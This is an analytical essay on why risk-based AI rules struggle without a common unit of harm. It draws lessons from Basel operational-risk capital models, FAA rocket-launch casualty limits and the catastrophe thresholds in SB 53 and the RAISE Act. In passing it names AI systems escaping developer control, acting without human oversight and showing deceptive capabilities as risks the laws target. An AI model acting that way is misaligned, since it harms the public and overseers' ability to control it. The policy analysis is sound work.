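# What risk-based AI requirements lose without a common loss scale

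## What is a common loss scale, and what do risk-based rules do with it?

Risk-based regulation sets stricter requirements for activities that carry more risk. In banking, the standard example, a bank with riskier loans must finance more of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Lawmakers have begun to write similar rules for artificial intelligence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires that measures for managing the risks of the most capable general-purpose models be proportionate to the severity and probability of those risks.

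To make requirements proportionate to risk, a regulator has to measure how much risk there is. Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm, where severity is the amount of a given type of harm, such as the number of deaths or injuries or the dollar value of damage. Likelihood is a probability for every type of harm, but severity is harder to measure because each type has its own unit. A common loss scale is a single unit, such as money, for all the harms a rule covers, so that a regulator can add and compare them. Banks can use money because that is what they lose. But AI developers' systems might help criminals steal, help terrorists make a biological weapon, distort an election or escape human control, and there is no accepted unit that covers all of these harms.

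Several proposals for AI nevertheless take finance as their model. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that AI oversight has two weaknesses that bank regulation had before the 2008 crisis: finding a risk does not ensure that anyone acts on it, and reviewing models one at a time misses risks that build up across a whole industry. He borrows from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the crisis, which raise capital requirements as risk rises and treat banks more strictly if their failure would endanger others. Other writers borrow financial regulation's institutions but not its calculations. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, wants a counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under government supervision. His reasons are that AI is technically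 complex and changes quickly, that developers know more than officials do, and that catastrophic risks call for action before the harm occurs. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan of this type.

A body like that could do much of its work without adding up harm, but capital requirements must rise with some measured quantity. Mehta's proposal starts from the computing power used in training rather than from harm.

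### How banks describe a loss

Some borrowers default every year. A bank can't know in advance how many will, but it can estimate a loss distribution, which gives the probability of losses of each size over a stated period, usually a year. Bank regulation relies mainly on two figures drawn from this distribution.

Expected loss is the average loss, found by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. For a single loan, the Basel Committee (2005), in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions*, calculates it by multiplying the probability of default, the amount outstanding at default, and the share of that amount the bank will not recover. A $1 million loan with a 2% chance of default within a year and a 40% loss on default has an expected loss of $8,000 a year. Banks treat expected loss as a cost of doing business and cover it from interest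 and provisions.

Value-at-risk is the loss that a bank will exceed with only a stated, small probability. At a confidence level of 99.9%, which the Basel II formula for loans uses, losses should exceed the value-at-risk in about one year out of a thousand. Capital covers the gap between the expected loss and the value-at-risk. The Basel Committee regards it as wasteful to require enough capital to survive the loss of every loan at once, because that event is so unlikely and the money has other uses. The confidence level therefore reflects how often supervisors are willing to see a bank fail. Value-at-risk does not measure how large losses are when they exceed it.

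### Four operations

Because these figures are expressed in money, a regulator or a bank's own managers can do four things with them. All four appear in the Joint Forum's *Trends in risk integration and aggregation* (2003), a survey of 31 financial institutions by international supervisors of banks, insurers and securities firms. Many of the institutions were trying to combine loan losses, trading losses, insurance claims and operational failures into one figure, the capital needed to absorb them.

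A common loss scale lets regulators add risks together, which they can't do when the risks are measured in different units. American regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Koessler and colleagues describe how the regulators later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the old sum of 90. They could combine the limits because all three already measured harm to people.

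They could also accept more of one risk in return for less of another. A bank that measures every activity on one scale can shrink those that earn little for the risk they carry and expand the rest. Koessler and colleagues describe a regulatory version, which sets limits for cyber and biological risks in the same units and at the same level so that spending on safety is consistent across the two.

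Diversification credit is a reduction in required capital because separate risks are unlikely to produce their worst losses together. Suppose a bank has two investments, each with a 2% chance of losing $50 million in a year. Each has a value-at-risk of $50 million at the 99.9% level, so a supervisor who added them would require $100 million. If the two are independent, the probability that both fail in the same year is 0.04%, which is below the 0.1% that the supervisor tolerates. Capital of $50 million is then enough for the pair (leaving aside the small deduction for expected loss), and the other $50 million is the credit. If the two always failed together, there would be no credit. The size of the credit therefore depends heavily on the correlation between risks, and the Joint Forum found that virtually no firm thought it had adequate data on correlations between different types of risk.

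The last operation is charging in proportion to risk. The Basel II formula gives every loan its own capital requirement, and the requirements add up to what the bank must hold. To keep this workable, the Basel Committee required each loan's charge to depend only on that loan, not on the portfolio it joins. The formula therefore could not account for how well diversified a particular bank was, so the Committee calibrated it to well-diversified banks and left the exceptions to supervisors. Charging each loan for its risk can thus conflict with giving credit for diversification, even when every loss is in dollars.

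A shared unit doesn't guarantee good numbers. Money makes the four operations possible, but doing them well also takes data. Some of the securities firms in the Joint Forum's survey said that no single metric could meaningfully capture all their risks, and regulators later abandoned banks' own models of operational risks such as fraud and system failure.

### Which arithmetic a scale allows

Not every set of numbers supports these operations. The usual explanation comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensations such as loudness. One member held that a numerical law of sensation was meaningless until somebody explained what adding two sensations would mean. Stevens replied that measurement is the assignment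 of numerals to things according to a rule, that different rules produce different scales, and that the rule determines which calculations make sense. Under his test, a calculation is legitimate if its conclusion stays the same when the numbers are changed in any way that preserves what the rule recorded.

At the bottom are numbers that serve only as names, like those on football shirts. Above them are three scales that matter for risk:

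| Scale | What the numbers record | Changes that preserve it | What becomes legitimate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any that keeps the order | Medians and percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Averages and standard deviations | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios, from a true zero | Multiplying by a positive constant | Statements such as "twice as much" | Length, weight, counts |

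Suppose a regulator grades AI incidents 1, 2 or 3 by severity, and the grades record only order. One developer has an incident of grade 1 and another of grade 3, while a second developer has two of grade 2. Both average 2. If the regulator relabels the top grade 10, the order stays the same, but the first developer's average rises to 5.5 while the second's stays at 2. Expected loss is an average, so it has no fixed meaning on an ordinal scale like this one.

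Relabelling the grades affects value-at-risk less, because it is a percentile. "In 99 years out of 100, no incident will be worse than grade 2" stays true under any relabelling that keeps the order. But the capital calculation subtracts expected loss from value-at-risk, and subtraction requires at least an interval scale. An interval scale is also enough for trading, which involves checking whether a reduction in one place matches an increase in another. A charge that doubles when risk doubles requires a scale with a true zero, as does a meaningful total. Celsius has no true zero, so a day at 20 degrees is not twice as warm as a day at 10, as the Fahrenheit figures of 68 and 50 show.

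Statisticians have never fully accepted these restrictions. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who apply his scheme ignore both the early criticisms of it and decades of progress in data analysis. This is a fair defence of a researcher exploring data, but it helps less with a rule that decides how much a company must pay, because the amount would depend on who chose the labels.

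Dollars and deaths each form a ratio scale because both counts start from zero. Each scale therefore supports all the arithmetic in the table. But there is no exchange rate between them to specify how much of one harm a rule treats as equal to a unit of the other.

### An invented developer

Imagine an AI developer whose systems create three risks each year. There is a 2% chance that criminals use its models in a cyberattack that costs $5 billion. There is a 1-in-10,000 chance that someone uses them to cause a biological event that kills 100,000 people. And there is a 1% chance that its models corrupt a national election. The developer can buy three safeguards, each costing $40 million a year and halving one of the probabilities.

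| Risk | Chance per year | Harm if it happens | Expected loss per year | What $40 million removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 2% | $5 billion | $100 million | $50 million of expected loss |
| Biological event | 0.01% | 100,000 deaths | 10 deaths | 5 expected deaths |
| Corrupted election | 1% | No agreed number | Unknown | Half a percentage point of probability |

Whether the cyber risk or the biological risk is larger depends on the dollar value assigned to a death, even when the developer, its models and its probabilities stay the same. At $10 million per death, the ten expected deaths from the biological risk come to $100 million, which equals the cyber risk. At $5 million per death the biological risk is half the size of the cyber risk, and at $20 million it is twice the size. Koessler and colleagues count the value of a human life among the thorny judgments involved in setting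 any limit on AI risk, and they note that companies already make such judgments implicitly whenever they decide to develop or release a system.

At the 99.9% level, the cyber risk has a value-at-risk of $5 billion, but the biological risk has a value-at-risk of zero deaths, because its probability of 0.01% is smaller than the 0.1% that the measure leaves out. The figure is still zero at 99.97%, a level the Joint Forum found firms using when they wanted a strong credit rating. A rule that copied either level from banking would require no capital for an event that kills 100,000 people. The exchange rate between deaths and dollars determines how the two risks rank by expected loss, but at these confidence levels no exchange rate would bring the biological event into the capital calculation.

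Suppose the developer will pay for only one safeguard. The cyber safeguard costs $40 million and removes $50 million of expected loss, so its benefit to society exceeds its cost, though much of the saving goes to people other than the developer. The biological safeguard costs $8 million for each expected death it prevents, so it is the better choice only if a death counts for more than $10 million.

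Comparing the election safeguard with the cyber safeguard requires a dollar value for the loss from a corrupted national election. The election safeguard halves a 1% chance of that loss, so it is worth more than the $50 million the cyber safeguard saves only if the loss is valued at more than $10 billion. A regulator could write $10 billion or $100 billion into a rule, but would have no accepted method for showing that either figure was wrong.

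## How did banks add up unlike operational risks, and why did regulators give up on their models?

Banks have spent years trying to add up risks that have little in common. Besides credit risk from bad loans and market risk from falling markets, they face what regulators call operational risks, such as a dishonest employee, a failed computer system, a flood or a lawsuit. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, write that the term caught on after Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 because a trader had hidden his bets on Asian markets from management. At first people used it for any risk that was neither a credit risk nor a market risk. Basel II, the predecessor of Basel III, defined it as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external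 events. This definition includes legal risk but excludes reputational risk and strategic risk, such as a bad decision to enter a new market.

Basel II sorted operational losses into a grid of 56 cells, one for each combination of eight business lines, such as retail banking and asset management, and seven event types, such as external fraud. The table lists the event types and the number of losses of €20,000 or more that banks using their own models recorded in a typical year. The counts come from the Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009).

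| Event type | Examples | Losses per year, all these banks together |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Embezzlement, unauthorised trades | 946 |
| External fraud | Robbery, forgery, hacking | 5,361 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Discrimination claims, injuries to staff | 1,654 |
| Clients, products and business practices | Aggressive selling, money laundering | 4,531 |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, vandalism | 269 |
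| Business disruption and system failures | Software faults, power cuts | 498 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Data-entry errors, missing documents | 7,687 |

That is nearly 21,000 losses a year, but some of the 56 cells had very little data. External fraud in retail banking accounted for about 4,600 of the losses, while 14 cells each had fewer than ten a year across all the banks.

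### From loss records to a capital figure

Basel II offered banks two simple ways to calculate capital for operational risk. A bank could hold 15% of its average gross income over three years, or 12% to 18%, depending on the business line. With its supervisor's approval, it could instead use its own model under the Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA). The rules, reprinted in the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), did not specify a type of model, but they required every bank using the AMA to meet a standard comparable to the one for loans, which meant covering losses over one year at the 99.9th percentile.

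Many banks used the loss distribution approach, described in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance for Data, Modeling, and Model Risk Management* (2014). A bank first chose its risk categories, which could be single cells of the grid or groups of cells. For each category, it estimated a frequency distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of losses in a year, and a severity distribution, which gives the probability that a single loss is a particular size.

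A computer then simulated a year by drawing a number of losses from the frequency distribution, say twelve, drawing twelve loss sizes from the severity distribution, and adding them up. After many thousands of simulated years, the bank had a distribution of annual losses for that category. It did the same for the other categories and combined the results into a distribution for the whole bank. The 99.9th percentile of that distribution was the starting point for its capital requirement.

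The calculation adds losses together at every stage, so it works only because a flood and a forged cheque are both entered as amounts of money. The distributions were difficult to estimate. Banks needed at least five years of their own loss records (three when they first adopted the AMA), but they were trying to estimate a loss so large that they should exceed it only once in a thousand years. The rules therefore made them also use losses at other banks, experts' assessments of severe scenarios, and indicators of how well the bank controlled its operations. Each bank decided how to weight the four kinds of evidence.

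Banks largely agreed on how to model the frequency of losses. In the Basel Committee's survey, 93% used the Poisson distribution, a standard curve for event counts that requires only the average count. They agreed much less on how to model severity, which matters more for the largest losses. Some fitted one curve to all their losses, while others used separate curves for ordinary and extreme losses. They chose from at least half a dozen families of curve. According to the Federal Reserve's guidance, standard statistical tests sometimes can't tell these curves apart, particularly at sizes where a bank has few losses or none, so a bank could end up choosing one by looking at a graph.

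A simulation by Peters and colleagues shows how sensitive the 99.9th percentile of a bank's annual loss was to assumptions about rare, large losses. They modelled a small bank with about 1,000 losses a year, of which ten on average came from a distribution that could produce very large ones. The bank lost €15 million in an average year, and the 99.9th percentile was €260 million. They then raised sigma, which controls how far the largest of those ten losses exceed the typical one, from 2.5 to 2.8. The average annual loss rose to €21 million, but the 99.9th percentile rose to €772 million.

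A real bank would have to estimate sigma from its own records, and five years at ten large losses a year would give it only 50 losses to work with. Even if the bank had picked the right family of curves, the standard error of its estimate (roughly, the size of a typical error) would be about 0.25, nearly as large as the difference between 2.5 and 2.8. The bank could easily mistake one value for the other and hold three times the capital it needed, or a third of it.

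### Combining the categories

Once a bank had a figure for each category, the default rule was to add them up. *Modeling Dependence*, a chapter in a textbook on Basel II, points out that this amounts to assuming the risks are perfectly correlated, so that the worst year for fraud is also the worst year for floods and lawsuits. A bank could instead use its own estimates of correlation, and usually hold less capital, if it satisfied its supervisor that the estimates were sound and allowed for uncertainty, especially in periods of stress.

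In 2008 the Basel Committee surveyed 42 banks that were using the AMA or seriously considered candidates for it. One bank put all its operational risks in a single category, two used more than 3,000, and nearly half used 20 or fewer. The Committee suspected that these choices reflected the modelers' preferences as much as real differences between the banks.

The Committee warned that models with few categories tended to produce lower capital, because models generally treated losses within a category as independent of one another. A bank that pooled its risks therefore got credit for diversification without having to justify any correlations. For example, a bank with two independent risks like the $50 million investments described earlier would need $100 million if it modelled them separately and added the results, but only $50 million if it pooled them. The Committee was also uneasy about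 models with thousands of categories, because it was hard to see how they arrived at their totals.

Among the 42 banks, 29% did not model dependence between categories. Six of the seven Japanese banks left it out, but only two of the 20 in the European group did. Banks most often based their estimates of dependence on expert judgement (40% of banks), followed by their own loss data (36%). Banks could name more than one basis, so these groups overlap.

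The banks that did model dependence often used a copula, a function that joins separate loss distributions and specifies how they move together. The most common was the Gaussian copula, which is based on the bell curve and was used by 36% of banks. Unless two risks are perfectly correlated, the link between them in a Gaussian copula fades as losses become more extreme, and a bank's capital depends on those extreme losses. The Committee said in 2009 that the Gaussian copula might understate the chance of several extreme losses happening together, and by 2014 American supervisors considered it inappropriate for modelling dependence between operational risks.

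*Modeling Dependence* cites a 2004 study by Chapelle, Crama, Hübner and Peters, who found that taking dependence into account could reduce the required capital by 30% to 40%. For a bank whose category figures added up to €1 billion, that is €300 million to €400 million. Insurers use similar models, and when ORIC International, an industry group, surveyed 22 of them in 2016, their reductions ranged from 16% to 85%. A range that wide reflects differences in how firms chose their correlations as well as differences in their risks. Supervisors had to decide whether to accept large reductions that, at many banks, were based mostly on somebody's judgement.

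### Why the Committee withdrew the models

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to abolish the AMA. It explained in *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) that the models were complex, and that banks built them in such different ways that nobody could compare the results. This made banks' capital figures more variable and weakened confidence in them. The Committee had warned in a 2009 report that banks with similar risks could hold different amounts of capital because they made different modelling choices.

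The simple alternatives weren't working well either, because they relied on gross income, which turned out to be a poor guide to operational risk. Peters and colleagues quote the Committee's finding that, during and after the financial crisis, capital under these methods had stayed stable or even fallen while operational losses became more frequent and severe.

The Committee's replacement was one formula for every bank. It starts with a business indicator, a measure of the volume of business that combines interest, leasing and dividend income with fees and trading results. Multiplying the indicator by fixed percentages, which rise with size, gives an amount called the business indicator component, or B. The formula then adjusts B for the bank's past losses. In the 2016 proposal, for all but the smallest banks and in millions of euros, it was:

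capital = 110 + (B − 110) × ln(e − 1 + L/B)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, e is about 2.718, and L is a loss component based on the previous ten years. Each euro of average annual losses adds seven euros to L, or 19 if it came from an event that cost more than €100 million.

A bank with a business indicator of €2 billion has a B of €260 million. If it has lost €37 million a year, all in small events, L is also about €260 million. The logarithm is then 1, and the bank must hold €260 million. Doubling those losses raises the requirement only to about €307 million, because the logarithm dampens the effect. With no losses, the bank would still need about €191 million.

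A large loss counts for more than smaller losses that add up to the same amount. If the bank's only loss in ten years was €370 million, which also averages €37 million a year, it must hold about €333 million. Once that loss is more than ten years old, the requirement falls to €191 million, even if the bank's risks have not changed.

The formula uses no grid or correlations. It still adds up losses from fraud, floods and lawsuits, but these losses have already happened, so the sum requires accurate records rather than a forecast of the worst year in a thousand.

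The version the Committee adopted in December 2017 used different percentages and let national regulators ignore loss history. If a regulator did so, the new percentages would set the example bank's requirement at €270 million, whatever the bank had lost.

### The critics and the state of adoption

Specialists in operational risk objected strongly to the proposed formula. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) tested it under hypothetical and realistic conditions in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* and found that it did not respond properly to changes in a bank's risks. Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 years of losses for a large bank and a small one, holding each bank's size and underlying risks constant. The large bank's requirement could more than double from one year to the next, so one large bank could face more than twice the requirement of another with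 identical risks. The small bank's requirement changed by only a few per cent.

They also complained that the formula leaves out losses at other banks, expert scenarios and indicators of how well a bank is run, so a bank that improves its controls gets no reward until its loss record improves. They preferred to keep the AMA and standardise how banks built their models.

The new formula is crude, as its critics said, but their alternative would have addressed only part of the Committee's complaint. If every bank had used the same family of curves and the same copula, supervisors could have compared the results more easily, but the banks would still have had too few large losses to estimate a 99.9th percentile with any confidence. A slight change in sigma would still have tripled the small bank's requirement.

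Regulators have since divided over whether past losses should count. ORX, an association through which financial firms share data on operational losses, tracks their decisions:

| Jurisdiction | Start date | Do past losses affect the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | January 2023 | No |
| Canada | February 2023 | Yes |
| Singapore | July 2024 | Yes, optional for smaller banks |
| European Union | January 2025 | No |
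| Switzerland | January 2025 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | No |

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority gave several reasons for leaving losses out. Very large operational losses are rare and differ so much from one another that one is generally a poor guide to the next, and old losses become less informative as a bank's business changes. The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, replied to the idea of ignoring losses by calling it a tax that grows progressively with the size of the organisation. That is a fair description. A bank can reduce such a charge by shrinking, but not by becoming safer. (Charges on AI developers based on size would raise the same difficulty.)

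By October 2025 the new operational risk standard was in effect in around 80% of the 27 member jurisdictions, according to the Basel Committee. The United States is the main holdout. Its largest banks still come under the older framework that relied on the AMA, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen. American regulators proposed a replacement in 2023, met a backlash, and issued a new version in March 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would abolish the old framework and set operational risk capital by business volume, with reductions for activities such as investment management that have had lower operational risk. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on 1 December 2026 that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the rules.

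Regulators stopped letting a bank's own model set its minimum capital requirement, but banks still model operational risk. Risk.net, a trade publication, reported in *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* that banks would reuse their AMA models for what the Basel rules call Pillar 2, under which supervisors assess each bank individually and can ask for extra capital. A model can still help managers see where losses might come from, even if its estimate of the worst year in a thousand is unreliable.

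### A bank's losses and society's losses

The models measured only the bank's own losses. Under the AMA rules, a bank counted what it paid on an employee's injury claim, but not the employee's pain or any lost earnings the payment didn't cover. Money laundering was also on the list of events, but a bank could earn fees for years by handling a drug cartel's money. Its loss came when the authorities fined it, and the size of the fine might have little to do with the harm the cartel caused.

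Banks could add up unlike harms without deciding how many euros an injury was worth, because courts, legislatures and negotiators had already converted it into a payment. If nobody made the bank pay for a harm, the bank had no loss to record.

Counting only a bank's own losses is reasonable for setting bank capital, which is meant to keep the bank solvent. AI safety rules, however, are mainly meant to protect other people. Suppose the invented developer, whose systems might help someone cause a biological event that kills 100,000 people, has assets of $50 billion. At $10 million per death, the deaths come to $1 trillion. The developer can't lose more than it has, so a model of its own losses would record at most a twentieth of that. If its systems corrupted an election and nobody could sue successfully, the model might record no loss.

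A regulator could copy the AMA and get a dollar figure for every AI risk, but the total would measure the risk to the developer's finances. Measuring harm to the public would require putting a dollar value directly on deaths and corrupted elections, which banks never had to do.

The definition of operational risk narrows the measure further. Because it excludes reputational risk, a bank does not count the business it loses when customers leave after a scandal. American rules also exclude forgone revenue and opportunity costs from the recorded loss. A bank could in principle express these losses in money, but it is hard to estimate how much revenue it would have earned without the scandal. An AI rule that counted only losses with a clear price would likewise omit many of the harms that prompted the rule, such as damage to public trust in elections.

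The banks' experience supports the case for a common loss scale, but it is also a reason to be cautious about relying on one. Banks could add the risks of fraud and floods only because they measured both in money. Supervisors still did not trust the totals, even though the banks recorded thousands of losses a year and had a fairly narrow definition of a loss. An AI regulator estimating the chance of a biological catastrophe would have no comparable record of past events. Agreement on the value of a death would let it add that risk to the risk of cyberattacks, but the total would be no more reliable than the probabilities used to calculate it.

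## Can total risk be known if each kind of harm has its own limit?

A regulator who doubts that anyone can put a dollar value on a corrupted election could set a separate limit for each kind of harm instead of trying to add them together. The limit on cyberattacks could be in dollars and the limit on biological weapons in deaths. A developer could then stay just below every limit, and nobody could say how much total harm that allowed. The regulators who set the American rocket-launch limits mentioned earlier had a milder version of this problem, even though all their limits were in the same unit.

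### Three limits for one rocket

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, measures the danger of a launch by the expected number of casualties, meaning members of the public killed or seriously injured. A figure of 30 in a million means that a million identical launches would cause 30 casualties on average. This differs from the probability of an accident, because one accident that injures 30 people counts the same as 30 accidents that injure one person each.

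The FAA described the history of its limits in the Federal Register (2014), when it proposed to change them. In 1999 it adopted the Air Force's limit of 30 in a million for falling debris. It then proposed a single limit of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast combined, and commenters objected that this was too low. The FAA considered a higher combined limit and called a total across all hazards the ideal approach, but it had no historical data to justify a higher number. It also doubted that it could add the hazards up, since debris, toxic gas and blast injure people in different ways and analysts made different cautious assumptions about each. In 2006 it gave each hazard its own limit of 30 in a million. A launch that reached all three limits would have a total risk of 90 in a million, three times the combined limit the FAA had proposed.

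Separate limits could also reject the safer of two launches. The FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* concerned a Falcon 9 rocket whose first stage was to fly back to Cape Canaveral. The launch's expected casualties were 86 in a million, almost all from debris, which put it far over the debris limit. A launch with 30 in a million from each of the three hazards would have been slightly more dangerous, at 90 in a million, but would not have needed a waiver.

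In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches under the old limit, the Air Force switched to a limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards together. The FAA followed with a limit of 1 in 10,000 in *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016). None of the nine commenters objected to adding up casualties from the three hazards, although this meant counting a serious injury from toxic gas the same as a death from debris.

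Even with a shared unit, the total was only rough. The FAA rounds its estimates to one significant figure, so a launch at 149 in a million rounds down to 100 in a million and passes. ACTA, a risk-analysis company, complained that the difference between 100 and 149 was real. The FAA replied that nobody could estimate the risk that precisely. The Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches, and valid methods still gave estimates from under 2% to over 4% for its chance of failing on one particular mission.

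The total also depends on what the regulator counts as one activity. The FAA once refused to set separate limits for a spacecraft's launch and its return to Earth, because two limits of 30 in a million would have allowed 60 in a million. In 2016 it gave each phase its own limit of 1 in 10,000, which allows 2 in 10,000 for the whole mission. It reasoned that launch and reentry are separate events because an operator can check a spacecraft in orbit before deciding whether to bring it down. ACTA pointed out that a spacecraft that fails the check will eventually fall anyway, and neither limit covers this. The FAA agreed, but said Congress had given it authority only over deliberate reentries. An AI regulator with a separate limit for each domain could likewise miss harms that fall outside all of them.

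### Adding probabilities instead of harms

The 2016 rule kept one group of separate limits. For each of the three hazards, an expendable rocket may expose any one member of the public to at most a 1-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. These limits are probabilities, so they can be added, and a given person's chance of being hurt by at least one of the hazards is at most 3 in a million.

An AI regulator could do the same without a common loss scale. Suppose it draws a line in each of ten domains, such as $1 billion of damage from a cyberattack or 1,000 deaths from a biological weapon, and limits the chance of crossing each line to 1 in 10,000 a year. The chance of crossing at least one line is then at most 1 in 1,000 a year, however the risks depend on one another. In 10,000 equally likely versions of next year, each line would be crossed in at most one, so at most ten versions would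 include a crossing, and fewer if some lines were crossed in the same version.

The price of this method is that every crossing counts the same. For the invented developer described earlier, the yearly chances of a cyberattack (2%), a corrupted election (1%) and a biological event (0.01%) add up to a ceiling of 3.01%. Each of its three possible safeguards halves one of them:

| Safeguard | Ceiling after buying it | Reduction, in percentage points |
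|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 2.01% | 1 |
| Corrupted election | 2.51% | 0.5 |
| Biological event | 3.005% | 0.005 |

A regulator who wanted the lowest ceiling would tell the developer to buy the biological safeguard last. The order would be the same even if the biological event killed 100 million people instead of 100,000.

The ceiling also rises when a regulator divides a domain. If it splits cyberattacks into attacks on banks, hospitals and power grids, and gives each a limit of 1 in 10,000, there are twelve limits instead of ten and the ceiling becomes 1.2 in 1,000. The developer is now allowed to run more risk, even though its models have not changed. The regulator could avoid this by setting the total first and dividing it among the domains, but it would then have to decide how much to give each domain, which is hard to do without comparing the harms.

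Adding probabilities works well when they are small, but it fails on the numbers that experts have given for AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. For each of the 24 risks they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to describe what might happen over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on the scale of global democratic collapse.

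The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments added no new safeguards specific to AI. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. The 18 figures add up to at least 180%, which is no use as an upper limit on the chance of at least one catastrophe because no probability can exceed 100%. Taken at face value, the answers imply that this chance is at least 21.5%. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't ask for this overall probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

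The risks also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so adding the two categories together would count some catastrophes twice. The individual figures may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in the risks over people with a record of accurate forecasts, and note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do.

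### Catastrophe as one thing or another

To add probabilities, a regulator needs a threshold for each kind of harm. Legislators have usually set two thresholds, joined by "or". California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable AI models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

California's law, listed in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder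 or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control.

This definition excludes an incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property, provided that no more than ten others are seriously injured, but includes one that seriously injures 51 people and damages no property. A legislature could count both kinds of harm together by expressing each as a share of its own threshold and adding the shares. The first incident would then score 0.8 for the deaths and 0.9 for the damage, for a total of 1.7, well above the limit of 1. But adding the shares would commit the legislature to treating one death or serious injury as equal to $20 million of damage.

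The words "single incident" also prevent losses from separate incidents from being added together. If a model stole $100 million from each of 20 banks and a court treated the thefts as separate incidents, none would reach the threshold, though the total would be $2 billion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that an earlier draft of the bill referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That wording would have made it easier to count the thefts together.

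Developers must still report some smaller incidents, because the duty covers any death or bodily injury that results from losing control of a model. A developer would have to report 40 deaths caused by an escaped model, but might have no duty to report 40 deaths from a weapon that terrorists built with a model's help.

California's July 2025 draft set the human threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. By the committee's September analysis, that figure had fallen to 50, while the financial threshold was still $1 billion. New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's January assessment, gives the act's thresholds as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), uses California's revised figures and takes effect on 1 January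 2027.

Companies use either-or definitions too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most serious risks from its models, defined severe harm in its April 2025 version as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Dividing each definition's financial threshold by its human one gives an apparent exchange rate:

| Definition | People | Money | Money per person |
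|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, earlier version | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| RAISE Act from January 2027 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
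| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

### Do these definitions put a price on a life?

The highest rate in the table is about a thousand times the lowest, but an either-or threshold need not express any exchange rate. The rates therefore don't necessarily show that the people who wrote these definitions disagree enormously about the value of a life, or that California's legislators doubled their own valuation in the summer of 2025. An airline may charge extra for a suitcase that weighs more than 23 kilograms or measures more than 158 centimetres because it considers either kind a nuisance, not because it considers a kilogram equal to about seven centimetres.

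Saeri and colleagues' choice of numbers supports this objection. They first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test, partly because some AI-related risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. This raised the apparent value of a life from $10,000 to $100,000, though the reason for the change had nothing to do with the value of a life. Their scale is also inconsistent between levels. The threshold between "substantial" and "severe" harm is about 100 casualties or $100 million, which gives $1 million per casualty, ten times the rate at the catastrophe threshold. They acknowledge that harms at the same level may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

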